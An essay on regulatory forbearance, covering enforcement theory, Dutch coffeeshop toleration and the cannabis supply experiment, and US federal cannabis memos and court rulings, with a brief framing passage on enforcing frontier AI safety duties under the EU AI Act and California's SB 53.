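# Regulatory forbearance toward known violations and the enforcement of AI safety rules

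## What regulatory forbearance is and why regulators practise it

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's deliberate decision not to enforce a rule against a breach it knows of, while the rule stays in force. Bank supervisors practise it when they let a bank stay open with less capital than the law requires. Dutch prosecutors practise it when they do not prosecute small cannabis sales, which remain a crime. Officials who hold back usually expect strict enforcement to do more harm than good. Critics answer that firms soon stop obeying a rule once they see others break it without being penalised. This dispute is old in banking, drug policy and environmental law, and it now extends to artificial intelligence. Since 2026, authorities in the European Union and California have had the power to enforce safety duties against the companies that train the most capable AI models, and they must decide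 whether to use that power.

The political scientist Alisha Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, defined the term as the "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law". "Intentional" implies that the regulator knows of the breach and could act on it, but chooses not to. "Revocable" means that the rule still binds the firm, the firm is still breaking it, and the regulator can change its mind. Most regulators have some legal freedom to choose which breaches to pursue and how. This is called enforcement discretion, and forbearance is one use of it.

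### Forbearance and its look-alikes

An imaginary paint factory has a permit that caps its solvent emissions at 50 tonnes a year, but it emits 60. An inspector has measured the excess and the environmental agency could fine the owner, but its director decides to take no action until the owner replaces an old dryer next spring. This is forbearance because the agency knows about the violation, has the power to punish it, and chooses not to for now. If any of these conditions were missing, it would be something else.

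A factory that emits 60 tonnes of a pollutant, more than the legal cap, may go unpunished for reasons other than forbearance. If no inspector has ever measured the emissions, the agency doesn't know about the breach and has decided nothing. If an inspector has reported them but the agency's only lawyer has a two-year backlog, the agency knows about the breach but lacks the staff to act. If the legislature passed the cap this year but postponed its start to 2028, the factory has a grace period, which lawmakers fixed in advance and which leaves the agency no choice to make. A permit clause that allows this one factory to emit 60 tonnes is a formal exemption, so there is no breach. If the legislature raises the cap to 65 tonnes for everyone, that is a change in the rule.

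These distinctions matter to the owner, who can plan around an exemption and defend it in court. Forbearance leaves the owner in violation of the law, and a new director may decide to enforce it.

The public can't tell several of these situations apart because it sees only that no fine was imposed. It would see the same thing if an investigation were unfinished, if the regulator were negotiating in private, or if the agency had examined an accusation and found it to be wrong. Anyone who alleges forbearance therefore has to show that a breach took place and that the regulator knew of it and had the means to act. Much of Holland's article concerns ways to distinguish politicians who are unable to enforce a law from those who are unwilling, since scholars had tended to attribute non-enforcement to weak states and short budgets.

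### Why regulators hold back

The most respectable reason for forbearance is that the rule fits the case badly. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) points out that a rule that strikes the right balance for a whole country will be too strict in some places and too lax in others, so perfect compliance would make the misfit worse. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) describes an example from California. A manufacturer persuaded the local air-pollution agency that using a thicker oil in its rolling mill would cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the scrubber the law required. The firm saved millions of dollars and the air was cleaner, although the firm was formally in breach.

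A related reason for forbearance is the burden of full enforcement. Inspectors from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, could cite many technical violations at the most careful building site, but according to Scholz they commonly let these pass if the contractor takes reasonable precautions and fixes glaring dangers at once. Enforcement also takes the regulator's time. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, remark that a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines.

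Regulators sometimes tolerate a breach because the conduct will soon be lawful. If the legislature has already voted to raise the paint factory's cap from January, a fine in November would punish conduct that will be legal within weeks, and forcing the owner to buy a filter would waste money. This justification depends on the forecast being right, because if an expected bill stalls, the agency will have tolerated the breach for no reason.

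Regulators also hold back on enforcement so that people keep giving them information. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on years of fieldwork in which Braithwaite followed inspectors into nursing homes and coal mines. Inspectors who came as stern enforcers learned little, while staff told friendly, persuasive inspectors about hazards, including some that head office had refused to pay to fix. But the staff talked partly because they feared being punished themselves, and Ayres and Braithwaite add that people would have no such reason to talk to an agency that never punishes anyone.

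Regulators and politicians may also have less creditable motives for forbearance. An agency may go easy on an industry because it depends on that industry for political support or because its officials hope for jobs there, which political scientists call capture. Politicians may tolerate violations to win votes. Holland extended her argument in a 2017 book on Latin American cities, *Forbearance as Redistribution*, where she treats tolerance of squatters and street vendors as an informal welfare policy. Where official social programmes are small or miss the poor, a mayor can help people by leaving their illegal houses standing. In an interview with PAW, Princeton's alumni magazine, she said that a quarter to a half of urban development in many of these cities was built informally. She also said that people who rely on this tolerance depend on the whims of politicians, who can withdraw it,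 and that slum landlords and mafia bosses move in to exploit them.

Forbearance can also serve as industrial policy, meaning state action to help chosen firms or sectors. A firm that escapes a costly rule can undercut a rival that obeys it. In *Governing through non-enforcement*, Dewey and Di Carlo compare this effect to a subsidy, one that is particularly appealing in Europe because EU law restricts open subsidies. Because enforcement agencies in rich democracies are often semi-independent, governments have to bring about forbearance indirectly. They can write loopholes or weak penalties into the law, understaff the agency, or delay fixing rules known to be defective.

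Dewey and Di Carlo's German case shows how hard it can be to distinguish forbearance from a lack of staff. Federal law sets the main taxes but the states collect them, and a revenue-sharing scheme takes away most of what a state gains from extra effort. By one estimate, Schleswig-Holstein would keep about 9 euros of an additional 100 in wage tax. In 2011 Bavaria employed about 1,790 tax auditors against a calculated need of 2,200, and a small Bavarian business could expect an audit roughly every 37 years, compared with a recommended interval of 20. Audit offices had complained about the shortage since the late 1990s, so ministers knew of it. Dewey and Di Carlo concede that it is difficult to establish whether ministers meant to favour local firms, since simply trying to save money would produce similar staffing figures. The case also fits the definition poorly, because a tax office that sends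 no auditor does not know which firms are cheating, which is closer to chosen ignorance than to forbearance toward a known breach.

A government can get much the same result as repealing a rule by enforcing it weakly and letting it become little known. Huisman (2018), in *Non-enforcement as a technique of governance*, argues that the Dutch state did this with rental housing. Tenants have strong rights on paper to secure tenure, capped rents and maintenance. But few people know the rules, and enforcement is so weak that these rights have become largely meaningless without the legislature having to vote to repeal them.

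### The deterrence condition

How much leniency can a rule stand before firms stop obeying it? The simplest answer treats the firm as a calculator. Write b for what the firm gains from the breach, p for the chance that the regulator detects it, F for the penalty, and t for the share of detected breaches that the regulator tolerates. A firm that breaks the rule pays the penalty with probability p(1 − t). Its expected penalty is therefore p(1 − t)F, and it complies if

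b ≤ p(1 − t)F.

Dividing both sides by pF gives b/(pF) ≤ 1 − t, and so t ≤ 1 − b/(pF). The break-even rate, the largest share of detected breaches that the regulator can tolerate before the firm does better by breaking the rule, is

t* = 1 − b/(pF).

A regulator can overlook some violations and still deter them only if the expected penalty under full enforcement, pF, exceeds the gain from the breach. If pF is twice the gain, the regulator can overlook half of what it finds. If pF is five times the gain, it can overlook four-fifths. If pF only equals the gain, overlooking any violations makes breaking the rule worthwhile in expectation.

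Suppose the paint factory saves €200,000 a year by keeping its old dryer, the agency has a 50% chance of detecting the excess, and the fine is €1 million. The expected penalty is €500,000 and t* is 0.6. If the agency then loses half its inspectors and the chance of detection falls to 25%, the expected penalty drops to €250,000 and t* to 0.2. An agency that tolerates half the breaches it finds would deter the owner before the cut but not after it, even though its policy on leniency has not changed. If the chance of detection falls below 20%, t* turns negative, and the owner gains by breaking the rule even when the agency punishes every breach it finds.

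This condition resembles a result in the economics of law enforcement. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of that field, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain that mistaken acquittals weaken deterrence because they lower the fine an offender can expect. Tolerating a breach lowers a firm's expected fine in the same way, but it is more dangerous because a firm may learn which breaches the regulator lets pass, whereas a wrongdoer can seldom count on a mistaken acquittal. For a firm that is sure of leniency, t equals 1 whatever the industry average, and no fine will deter it.

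Economists in this tradition do not want every breach punished. In *Crime and Punishment*, the essay that revived the subject, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) asked how many offences society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. Polinsky and Shavell answer that some under-deterrence is best, because detection costs money and the extra offenders who would escape if there were slightly less of it gain about as much as they harm others. This is a reason to look less hard for breaches, but not to ignore those a regulator has already found.

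The calculation depends on strong assumptions. Scholz lists four behind the simple deterrence model: firms are fully informed and maximise their own advantage, the law defines misconduct clearly, legal punishment is the main reason to comply, and agencies detect and punish as well as their resources allow. His own research gave him reason to doubt the model, because plants became safer after OSHA penalised them but the size of the penalty made little difference. He and a colleague concluded that the inspections worked by drawing managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked and would want to fix. The fines were tiny, so the finding is weak evidence of how firms would respond to penalties large enough to harm them financially.

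The condition also assumes that t is a fixed number that the firm takes as given, and much of the case for forbearance depends on dropping that assumption.

### Leniency that a firm can lose

In his 1984 article, Scholz modelled enforcement as a repeated game between one firm and one agency. In each round the firm either complies or evades, and the agency is either strict or flexible, meaning that it overlooks technical breaches where the overall result is good. He based two of the four outcomes loosely on real pollution cases in California and made up the other two.

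| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons of pollution cut; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do best to be hostile. Evading saves the firm $1 million and strictness gains the agency 25 tons, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although mutual cooperation would have given them 100 tons at $2 million.

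When a firm and an agency deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can encourage cooperation by playing tit for tat, which means being flexible at first, strict in the round after any evasion, and flexible again once the firm complies. A firm that evades once saves $1 million now, but returning to compliance under a strict agency the next year costs it $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion therefore pays only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. Scholz put the figure for an average industrial company at about 80 cents, based on a cost of capital of around 20 per cent, so such a company should cooperate out of self-interest alone.

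Leniency here raises compliance because the regulator can withdraw it. In the deterrence condition, t then depends on the firm's own conduct, and is high for a firm with a good record and zero for one that has just cheated. Letting firms choose their methods strengthens the effect. In another of Scholz's examples, firms cooperate only if they value a dollar in the next round at more than 67 cents, but the threshold falls to 23 cents once cooperative firms can meet the same goal 10 per cent more cheaply than the rulebook allows.

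In the same model, the arrangement fails if the agency doesn't find out soon enough what the firm did. If detection takes two years instead of one, the 80 cents shrink to 64, and if the agency never finds out, the firm gains by cheating. The arrangement also fails with a company close to bankruptcy, which cares little about next year and will take the saving now. Capture removes the threat of punishment. If going easy earned the agency political support that it valued as highly as 26 tons of pollution, it would go easy on every firm, and every firm would do best to evade. The dollar figures are illustrative, but some field evidence supports the approach. Scholz reported in 1997 that OSHA jurisdictions with a cooperative style, which punished less often but more severely, reduced injuries more efficiently than jurisdictions that applied the rules strictly.

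Ayres and Braithwaite reached the same strategy from a different view of what motivates people. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, the same manager might chase profit one month and put duty first the next, and profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted. An agency that starts with punishment insults well-meaning people and teaches an industry to resist, but the rest can exploit an agency that only persuades. Their answer, responsive regulation, starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if the firm does not cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, still count the theory among the foundations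 of their field.

The pyramid's intermediate sanctions matter as much as its most severe one. A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is taking a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the stations know this. Forbearance then becomes the default because the regulator has no sanction proportionate to the breach. With intermediate sanctions, the regulator can respond to each refusal to comply with a slightly harsher penalty, as US air-pollution agencies do by raising fines for repeat violators. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a purely profit-driven firm that the regulator deals with only once. Their evidence comes from interviews and observation, which can show that managers have mixed motives but cannot measure how much the pyramid increases compliance.

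The two accounts differ on what a firm learns from an unpunished breach. On the deterrence view, it learns that the expected penalty for breaking the rule has fallen. For Scholz, and for Ayres and Braithwaite, it learns that the regulator is keeping its side of a bargain. This requires that the firm and the regulator will deal with each other again, that the regulator can tell good faith from bad, and that a harsher response is ready and credible. Neither account supports leniency by a regulator that cannot detect breaches or cannot punish them.

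Frontier AI duties are the legal obligations of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies it covers. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers and can demand documents, and the Commission can impose fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess severe risks from their models and what they will do about them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under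 that law.

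## Dutch coffeeshops and the published conditions for tolerated cannabis sales

Dutch coffeeshops have sold cannabis openly since the 1970s, although selling it has remained a crime. In 1976 parliament amended the Opium Act, the country's main drug law, to separate cannabis, a "soft" drug, from "hard" drugs such as heroin and cocaine. The maximum sentence for dealing in hard drugs became twelve years. For cannabis it became four years for import or export and two years for other dealing, according to *Beleid*, Blankenburg's essay on how Dutch officials use policy to soften statutes. Parliament kept the ban on cannabis because international treaties required one.

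Dutch law lets prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. In 1976 the heads of the prosecution service used this freedom to issue written guidelines that treated possession of up to 30 grams of cannabis as negligible. The policy of non-enforcement also covered sales up to that amount, which was generous, since few users smoked more than 10 grams a month. In late 1995, after complaints at home and abroad, the authorities cut the limit to 5 grams (MacCoun and Reuter, 1997, *Interpreting Dutch Cannabis Policy*).

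The policy rested on the Dutch suspicion that dealers led cannabis users to hard drugs, as MacCoun (2011) explains in *What can we learn from the Dutch cannabis coffeeshop system*. The Dutch reasoned that if users could buy cannabis from a shop that sold no hard drugs, they would not meet people who sold or used them. Many politicians elsewhere believed that cannabis itself led users to heroin.

The Dutch call such a policy *gedoogbeleid*, a policy of toleration. A cannabis user can rely on a published guideline, whereas the paint factory's owner depends on one director's goodwill. If a prosecutor brings charges over a small amount for personal use, the defence lawyer can cite the guideline and ask the court to dismiss the case. Blankenburg explains that the law requires prosecutors to treat people equally and act predictably, so they may not decide at whim whom to spare. They can change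 the guideline, as they did in 1995, but the change must apply to everyone.

### What happens to a shop that breaks a condition

Between 1976 and 1986 the authorities settled on five conditions under which a shop could avoid prosecution. It could not advertise, sell hard drugs, sell to minors, exceed the quantity limit per transaction or disturb the public. In late 1995 they added a 500-gram limit on a shop's stock. Under the present rules a shop may sell an adult no more than 5 grams a day. It is also in breach if hard drugs or anyone under 18 are on the premises, even if a customer brought them in, so staff have to police their customers.

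Suppose an Amsterdam shop keeps 800 grams of cannabis behind the counter, 300 grams over the limit. The police must make at least two unannounced visits to each shop a year, and staff have to let them in. If officers find the excess, the mayor, who is responsible for public order, can close the shop for a short period, a long period or permanently. Prosecutors can also bring charges, because the shop no longer meets the conditions of the policy that protected it. Around 2010, the maximum penalty for commercial possession or sale was six years in prison, a fine of €67,000 or both, according to *Toleration by Victimized Coffeeshops in Amsterdam* (Jacques and Moeller, 2021).

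In August 2026 the city of Maastricht began investigating whether coffeeshops had broken the advertising ban by giving presents to new students, according to cannabisindustrie.nl's *Gemeente Maastricht start onderzoek naar cadeautjes van coffeeshops voor studenten* (2026). The shops are only suspected of a violation until the city decides.

A shop that sells one customer a sixth gram earns a few euros but risks closure, so in the deterrence condition the penalty F is very large compared with the gain b. The chance of detection p varies more from one violation to another. Any visit will expose an oversized stock or a poster in the window, but an officer who comes two or three times a year will rarely witness a sale of 6 grams.

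In the early years, shops tested the limits when enforcement was looser. The Ministry of Justice gave local authorities more discretion in 1980, and the big cities became more lenient while some smaller towns became stricter. MacCoun and Reuter cite a geographer's maps of Amsterdam that show 9 cannabis shops in 1980, 71 in 1985 and 102 in 1988. The first shops were in back streets, but later ones were in prominent places and promoted the drug more openly. According to Blankenburg, some put flashing cannabis leaves in their windows despite the advertising ban. The police closed a few shops with great publicity to warn the others, but after a while the violations resumed. In 1996 a city mayor announced licences for shops that kept to the rules and closure for those that didn't.

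The number of coffeeshops has fallen by more than half since the 1990s. MacCoun and Reuter put it at 1,200 to 1,500 in that decade, while the Dutch government's *Background information and experiment design* gives about 570, in 102 municipalities.

### The supply gap

The authorities tolerate sales to customers but not the supply of cannabis to the shops. Growing it for the trade and delivering it to a shop remain crimes that the police pursue, so even a shop that obeys every condition has to buy from criminals. The Dutch call this the back-door problem. RAND's *Evaluating the controlled cannabis supply chain experiment in the Netherlands* explains that it leaves officials with little control over the quality or origin of what the shops sell and gives organised crime a steady market.

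The 500-gram stock limit forces shops to restock often through the back door. That amount supplies only 100 customers who each buy the maximum, so a busy shop may need several deliveries a day. The average shop in central Amsterdam employed a "runner" to bring in more stock.

People who trade at the back door have little recourse when something goes wrong. One employee told Jacques that robbers had taken two or three kilos from the owners of her shop, several times what a shop may keep on the premises. She thought the owners had done nothing about it. Jacques and Moeller did not interview the owners, but suspect the owners did not want to tell the police about a robbery that arose from a wholesale drug deal.

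The ban on wholesale supply has the advantage of keeping cannabis expensive. In 1995 the Dutch authorities seized 332 tonnes of cannabis, about 44 per cent of all the cannabis seized in the European Union. A gram cost between $2.50 and $12.50 in a coffeeshop, similar to the $1.50 to $15 that Americans paid illegal dealers. MacCoun suggests that high prices may explain why the Dutch use less cannabis than one would expect in an unrestricted market. He calls the system "ambiguous by design", because the ambiguity gives officials influence over prices and sales that they might lose under full legalisation. But the high prices also benefit illegal growers.

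### Cannabis use and the separation of markets

Critics of toleration predicted that more people would take up cannabis. MacCoun and Reuter found 15 usable comparisons between surveys from the 1990s that matched in year, age group and type of question. In the three that compared the whole of the Netherlands with the whole of the United States, where selling and possessing cannabis were illegal, the average difference was 1 per cent, within the surveys' margin of error. Rates of use were higher in Amsterdam than in the United States, similar in Utrecht and lower in Tilburg.

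The comparisons with neighbouring countries are harder to interpret because they set cities against whole countries. Eighteen-year-olds in Copenhagen were much more likely to use cannabis than Dutch 18-year-olds, but use was higher in Amsterdam than in Denmark as a whole and far higher than in West Germany. MacCoun and Reuter concluded that cannabis use was about as common in the Netherlands as in the United States and somewhat more common than in neighbouring countries.

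Changes over time are better evidence of the policy's effect. Cannabis use among Dutch adolescents was falling slightly before 1976, and the new guidelines made little or no difference for about seven years. Use then rose steeply. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of Dutch people aged 18 to 20 who had tried cannabis rose from 15 to 44 per cent, and the share who had used it in the past month rose from 8.5 to 18.5 per cent.

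To see whether the coffeeshops caused the rise, MacCoun and Reuter compared the Dutch figures with surveys of American high-school seniors and of young people in Oslo, two places with strict bans. From 1992 to 1996, use rose sharply in all three, so something other than Dutch policy probably caused the increase in those years. From 1984 to 1992, however, use rose in the Netherlands, fell in the United States and stayed roughly level in Oslo. This earlier period provides the best evidence that the policy increased use.

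MacCoun and Reuter explain the delay by separating the effects of leniency toward users from those of commercial sale. Cannabis use did not visibly change when users were spared prosecution, but it grew once shops multiplied and began to promote the drug. If they are right, part of the harm came from weak enforcement of the advertising condition rather than from toleration itself. The evidence is too limited to show whether they are. The early Dutch surveys used different questions and samples, nobody recorded how strictly the police enforced the law just before 1976, and data from a single country cannot separate the effect of the shops from that of everything else that changed in the 1980s.

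MacCoun's 2011 review found that cannabis use rose modestly as shops opened and fell modestly when the number of shops later declined. Dutch patterns of use were typical for Europe. The shops did not seem to lead people into heavier or longer use, although Dutch people sought treatment for cannabis problems more often than people elsewhere in Europe.

The evidence that coffeeshops met their original aim of separating the two markets is encouraging but indirect. In Amsterdam, 22 per cent of people who had ever used cannabis had also tried cocaine, compared with 33 per cent in the United States. MacCoun's review, which covered more countries and later data, found that the shops may have somewhat weakened the link between cannabis and cocaine or amphetamines. A second review from 2011, *Buying cannabis in 'coffee shops'*, reached a similar conclusion but noted that organised crime and drug tourists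 had led local authorities to tighten the rules. These comparisons can't rule out other explanations. If cocaine was harder to find in Amsterdam than in American cities, fewer cannabis users would have tried it there even without coffeeshops.

### Why shop staff hesitate to call the police

A regulator that tolerates a breach on strict conditions may learn less about what happens afterwards. Jacques interviewed an owner or employee at each of 50 of the 84 coffeeshops in and around Amsterdam's Red Light District, mostly between 2008 and 2010. He asked about crimes against the shops and how staff responded.

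Coffeeshop staff tolerated many offences. They painted over graffiti and replaced stolen ashtrays, usually because they found out too late to know who was responsible. They also let more serious offences go. One woman handed counterfeit notes back to customers, although the law required her to confiscate them and tell the police. One man did not respond after a homeless person attacked him with a bottle, because he thought any response would only make the feud worse. Jacques and Moeller conclude that doing nothing often appealed to staff because it took no time and did not escalate the conflict.

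Most of these reasons would apply to any small business. Moeller and Jacques, in *Amsterdam Coffeeshops, Victimization, and Police Mobilization*, found two that are specific to coffeeshops. Some staff feared that officers who came about a theft might notice a breach of the conditions, such as hard drugs that a customer had brought in. Others worried about the shop's reputation, and one employee said each incident left "a bad mark" even when the shop was blameless. If such fears keep victims from reporting crimes, police statistics will understate crime against coffeeshops.

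Other evidence from the same shops suggests that the effect is limited. An earlier comparison found that coffeeshops called the police about as often as bars did and more often than street dealers did. Staff also reported crimes when they needed a police report for an insurance claim or a tax deduction. The employee who worried about a bad mark said that officers came quickly when he needed them, and Moeller and Jacques suggest that some shops obey the conditions partly to keep that protection. They also propose a new condition requiring shops to report serious crimes. The interviews show that the fear exists, but they don't measure how many crimes go unreported because of it, and they were conducted in one tourist district more than fifteen years ago.

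### Whose rule-breaking the public will tolerate

Dutch conservatives have often attacked *gedoogbeleid* as a legacy of the permissive 1960s. In *Refraining from Legal Action against Rule Violations*, Mascini and Houtman (2010) tested whether conservatives object to every kind of toleration and progressives accept it. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,892 Dutch residents about toleration in general and about specific violations by different kinds of offender.

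Conservatives were more likely to oppose toleration in general. They were also the most opposed to leniency toward unemployed people who did not apply for jobs and migrants who stayed in the country illegally. But they were the least opposed when the offender was an official body, such as Schiphol airport exceeding its noise limits or the police eavesdropping on suspects without a judge's approval. *Resisting administrative tolerance in the Netherlands* (2011), a later article on the survey, argues that conservatives dislike toleration in general because the word makes them think of marginal people who break the law.

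People's views on forbearance thus seem to depend heavily on who benefits. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show whether any of these kinds of toleration led to more violations.

### The controlled supply experiment

For decades, mayors and members of parliament asked for a legal way to supply the shops, and successive governments refused, citing international agreements. In 2017 a new coalition agreed to an experiment that allows up to ten commercial growers to supply coffeeshops in ten municipalities, including Groningen, Tilburg and Breda. The growers have a temporary exemption from the Opium Act, so their supply is legal rather than a violation the government tolerates.

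Researchers from RAND Europe, the Trimbos Institute and the firm Breuer&Intraval are comparing the ten municipalities with ten others where the old system continues. They collected data before the experiment began and will do so again in each of its four years. Comparing changes in the two groups should help them distinguish the effects of legal supply from national trends, although the participating municipalities were not chosen at random.

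Legal cannabis went on sale in Tilburg and Breda in late 2023, and in the other municipalities in 2024. At first, shops could sell both legal and illegal stock. The main phase began on 7 April 2025, when they had to stop selling illegally grown cannabis. Hash, the pressed resin of the plant, was an exception because the licensed growers could not yet make enough. The government announced in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the mayors would tolerate sales of illegal hash until 1 September 2025 and would not extend the deadline again. The mayors also urged shops to prepare by buying more legal hash before the deadline.

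Many customers were used to Moroccan hash, and some observers doubted that they would accept the change. One researcher warned that sales of the hash might well move to the streets (DutchNews.nl, 2025, citing another newspaper).

*Onderzoek Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen* (Mennes, Hoorens and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in September 2026, covering April 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The legal supply chain was working, and shops in the experiment offered a wider range of products than before. The price of cannabis flower had fallen more than in the comparison towns, but hash had become more expensive, at €21.12 a gram according to cannabisindustrie.nl's *Vervolgmeting wietexperiment september 2026* (2026). Shops had trouble getting enough varieties of legal hash and complained about the tracking system's paperwork. In November the government sent parliament a correction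 to the report, which did not change its findings, according to the Dutch government's *Verzamelbrief drugsbeleid* (2026).

The illegal market has not visibly shrunk. OOG Groningen's *Eerste resultaten wietproef* (2026) reported that the number of coffeeshop visitors and their cannabis use stayed about the same, and Nieuws.nl's *Illegale cannabismarkt houdt stand bij wietproef* (2026) noted no large differences yet between towns inside and outside the experiment. RAND considers it too early to draw conclusions on either point. A large national effect would be surprising anyway, because researchers expected only 75 shops, about one in eight, to take part, and the rest still buy from illegal growers.

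Officials can now inspect the suppliers as well as the shops. In the first full year, inspectors made 46 visits to the ten growers and recorded 42 violations, almost all errors in the tracking system or gaps in site security. They issued 19 warnings and four fines of between €1,000 and €20,000, and found no sign of criminal involvement, according to DutchNews.nl's *One year of “legal” Dutch cannabis, with no signs of crime*. The same inspectorate made 375 visits to coffeeshops in the experiment in 2025. It sends each report to the municipality, where the mayor decides whether the shop broke a rule and sets any penalty, according to MMJDaily's *42 violations found among cannabis growers in ongoing cannabis experiment*. A grower in the experiment who makes a record-keeping mistake can now get a warning or a fine, while criminal prosecution is the only sanction available against the illegal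 growers who supply the other shops.

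## US federal cannabis law and forbearance that can be withdrawn

American cannabis sellers have never been able to cite in court the federal policies under which their industry grew, whereas a Dutch defendant can cite the prosecutors' published cannabis guideline. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 bans growing, selling and possessing cannabis, and for decades it kept the whole plant in Schedule I, its strictest category. Many states have legalised cannabis under state law, but a state cannot repeal a federal ban. A state-licensed shop therefore committed a federal crime with every sale, and its licence made it easy for federal prosecutors to find.

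### The Ogden and Cole memos

The Justice Department first set out a national policy of leniency in October 2009. In *Investigations and Prosecutions in States Authorizing the Medical Use of Marijuana*, Deputy Attorney General David Ogden (2009) told prosecutors not to focus resources on people in "clear and unambiguous compliance" with state medical cannabis laws. He had in mind people with cancer or other serious illnesses and the caregivers who supplied them. Businesses that sold cannabis unlawfully for profit remained a priority for prosecution.

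States took the memo as permission for much more. Before 2009, most states with medical cannabis laws expected patients to grow their own or get it from a caregiver, because officials feared large suppliers would be easy targets for federal agents. Only three states allowed commercial supply in 2008, but all 30 medical states did by the end of 2017, according to the law professor Robert Mikos in Vanderbilt University's *Jeff Sessions Rescinds Obama-Era Enforcement Guidance* (2018). He considers the federal guidance critical to the industry's growth. The timing fits his view, but public support for legalisation was also rising, so the memo was probably not the only cause.

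The department soon tried to correct this reading. By May 2011, US Attorneys, who head the federal prosecutors' offices in each district, had written to officials in six states threatening to prosecute licensed suppliers and state employees. The ACLU (2011), a civil-liberties group, protested that the letters contradicted the department's stated policy. In June, Ogden's successor, James Cole, backed the US Attorneys in *Guidance Regarding the Ogden Memo* (2011). Plans for some growing centres called for tens of thousands of plants, and Cole wrote that the earlier memo "was never intended to shield such activities".

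Two years later the department became more lenient. Colorado and Washington had legalised recreational cannabis, and Cole (2013), in *Guidance Regarding Marijuana Enforcement*, told prosecutors to concentrate on conduct that threatened any of eight federal priorities. These were to prevent:

- sales to minors
- revenue going to gangs and cartels
- the movement of cannabis into states where it was illegal
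- the use of licensed businesses as cover for other crimes
- violence and the use of guns in the trade
- drugged driving and other harm to public health
- growing on public land
- possession or use on federal property

Cole also told prosecutors to stop treating the size of a business as sufficient evidence of a threat. In return, he expected states to regulate the trade strictly, in practice as well as on paper. If a state failed, the federal government could challenge its whole regulatory system and continue to prosecute individual sellers. The Dutch conditions apply to each coffeeshop, but much of Cole's policy depended on how well states regulated the trade. He set no numerical test of their performance. In written questions to Cole (2013), Senator Charles Grassley asked how the department would know whether its policy of "trust but verify" had worked without metrics.

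### What prosecutors did after the withdrawal

On 4 January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Ogden memo, both Cole memos and two related documents in a three-paragraph memo, *Marijuana Enforcement* (Sessions 2018). The Justice Department announced the decision as "a return to the rule of law", but Sessions did not tell prosecutors to bring more cases. He called the earlier guidance "unnecessary" because prosecutors already had general principles for choosing cases, such as the seriousness of the crime and the deterrent effect of prosecution.

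The US Attorney for Colorado replied that his office had already been following those principles and would continue to pursue the people who posed the greatest safety threats. Mikos thought a crackdown unlikely because Colorado alone had more than 600 licensed suppliers, too many for its federal prosecutors to take on, and because a US Attorney who hoped to win local office would not want to anger voters. Two years later, the law professor Zachary Price (2020) wrote in *The Enforcement Mess* that the administration appeared not to have resumed meaningful enforcement. He thought it had judged this politically impossible because the industry was by then worth billions of dollars.

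Although the government could withdraw its forbearance quickly, it could not easily restore the ban in practice. A bargain like Scholz's depends on the threat of a general crackdown, and by 2018 that threat was no longer very credible, although prosecutors could still charge any single business as a warning to others.

### What a memo is worth in court

US courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a law. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. An appeals court sided with them, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals.

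Justice William Rehnquist explained that an agency has to weigh whether a violation took place, whether it would win the case and whether its money would be better spent elsewhere. It knows more about these matters than a judge does. An agency that declines to act also usually isn't coercing anyone, so people have less need of a court's protection. Congress can overcome the presumption against judicial review by passing a law that says when the agency must act. The Court left open what would happen if an agency "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicated its duties.

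Courts will therefore rarely order stricter enforcement or hold the government to its leniency. Ogden and Cole both wrote that their memos created no rights and gave no defence to a federal charge. In 2012, according to Price, a federal judge in Montana accepted that officials' words, as the news media reported them, had convinced people that they could sell medical cannabis without fear of federal prosecution, but still refused to let a defendant rely on them. Courts sometimes protect people if officials told them that their conduct was lawful, but not if officials told them only that they would not be prosecuted. Price calls the doctrine harsh but mostly necessary, since otherwise officials could rewrite a law by promising not to enforce it.

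In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Trump administration could not end DACA, a programme that deferred the deportation of people who had come to the United States as children, without properly considering how recipients had come to rely on it. Price thinks the ruling was probably a one-off. If courts applied it widely, he argues, officials would have more reason to announce leniency toward violations of laws they dislike, because their successors would find it harder to reverse. DACA also allowed people to apply for work permits, whereas the cannabis memos gave sellers no benefit beyond a lower risk of prosecution.

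Congress has given medical cannabis businesses stronger protection. In December 2014 it attached a condition, called a rider, to a spending law. The rider bars the Justice Department from using its funds to prevent states from implementing their medical cannabis laws. Defendants in ten appeals then argued that the department could not pay for their prosecutions. They included people accused of running four cannabis stores in the Los Angeles area and others accused of growing more than 30,000 plants near Fresno.

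The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely agreed with them in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016). It held that the rider protects anyone who fully complies with state medical cannabis law, and it sent the cases back so that the defendants could try to prove that they had. A seller who breaks even one state condition on growing or selling loses the protection. The rider can also stop a case after a guilty plea, as in *United States v. Pisarski* (2020), where the same court upheld an order that halted spending on the prosecution of growers who had already pleaded guilty.

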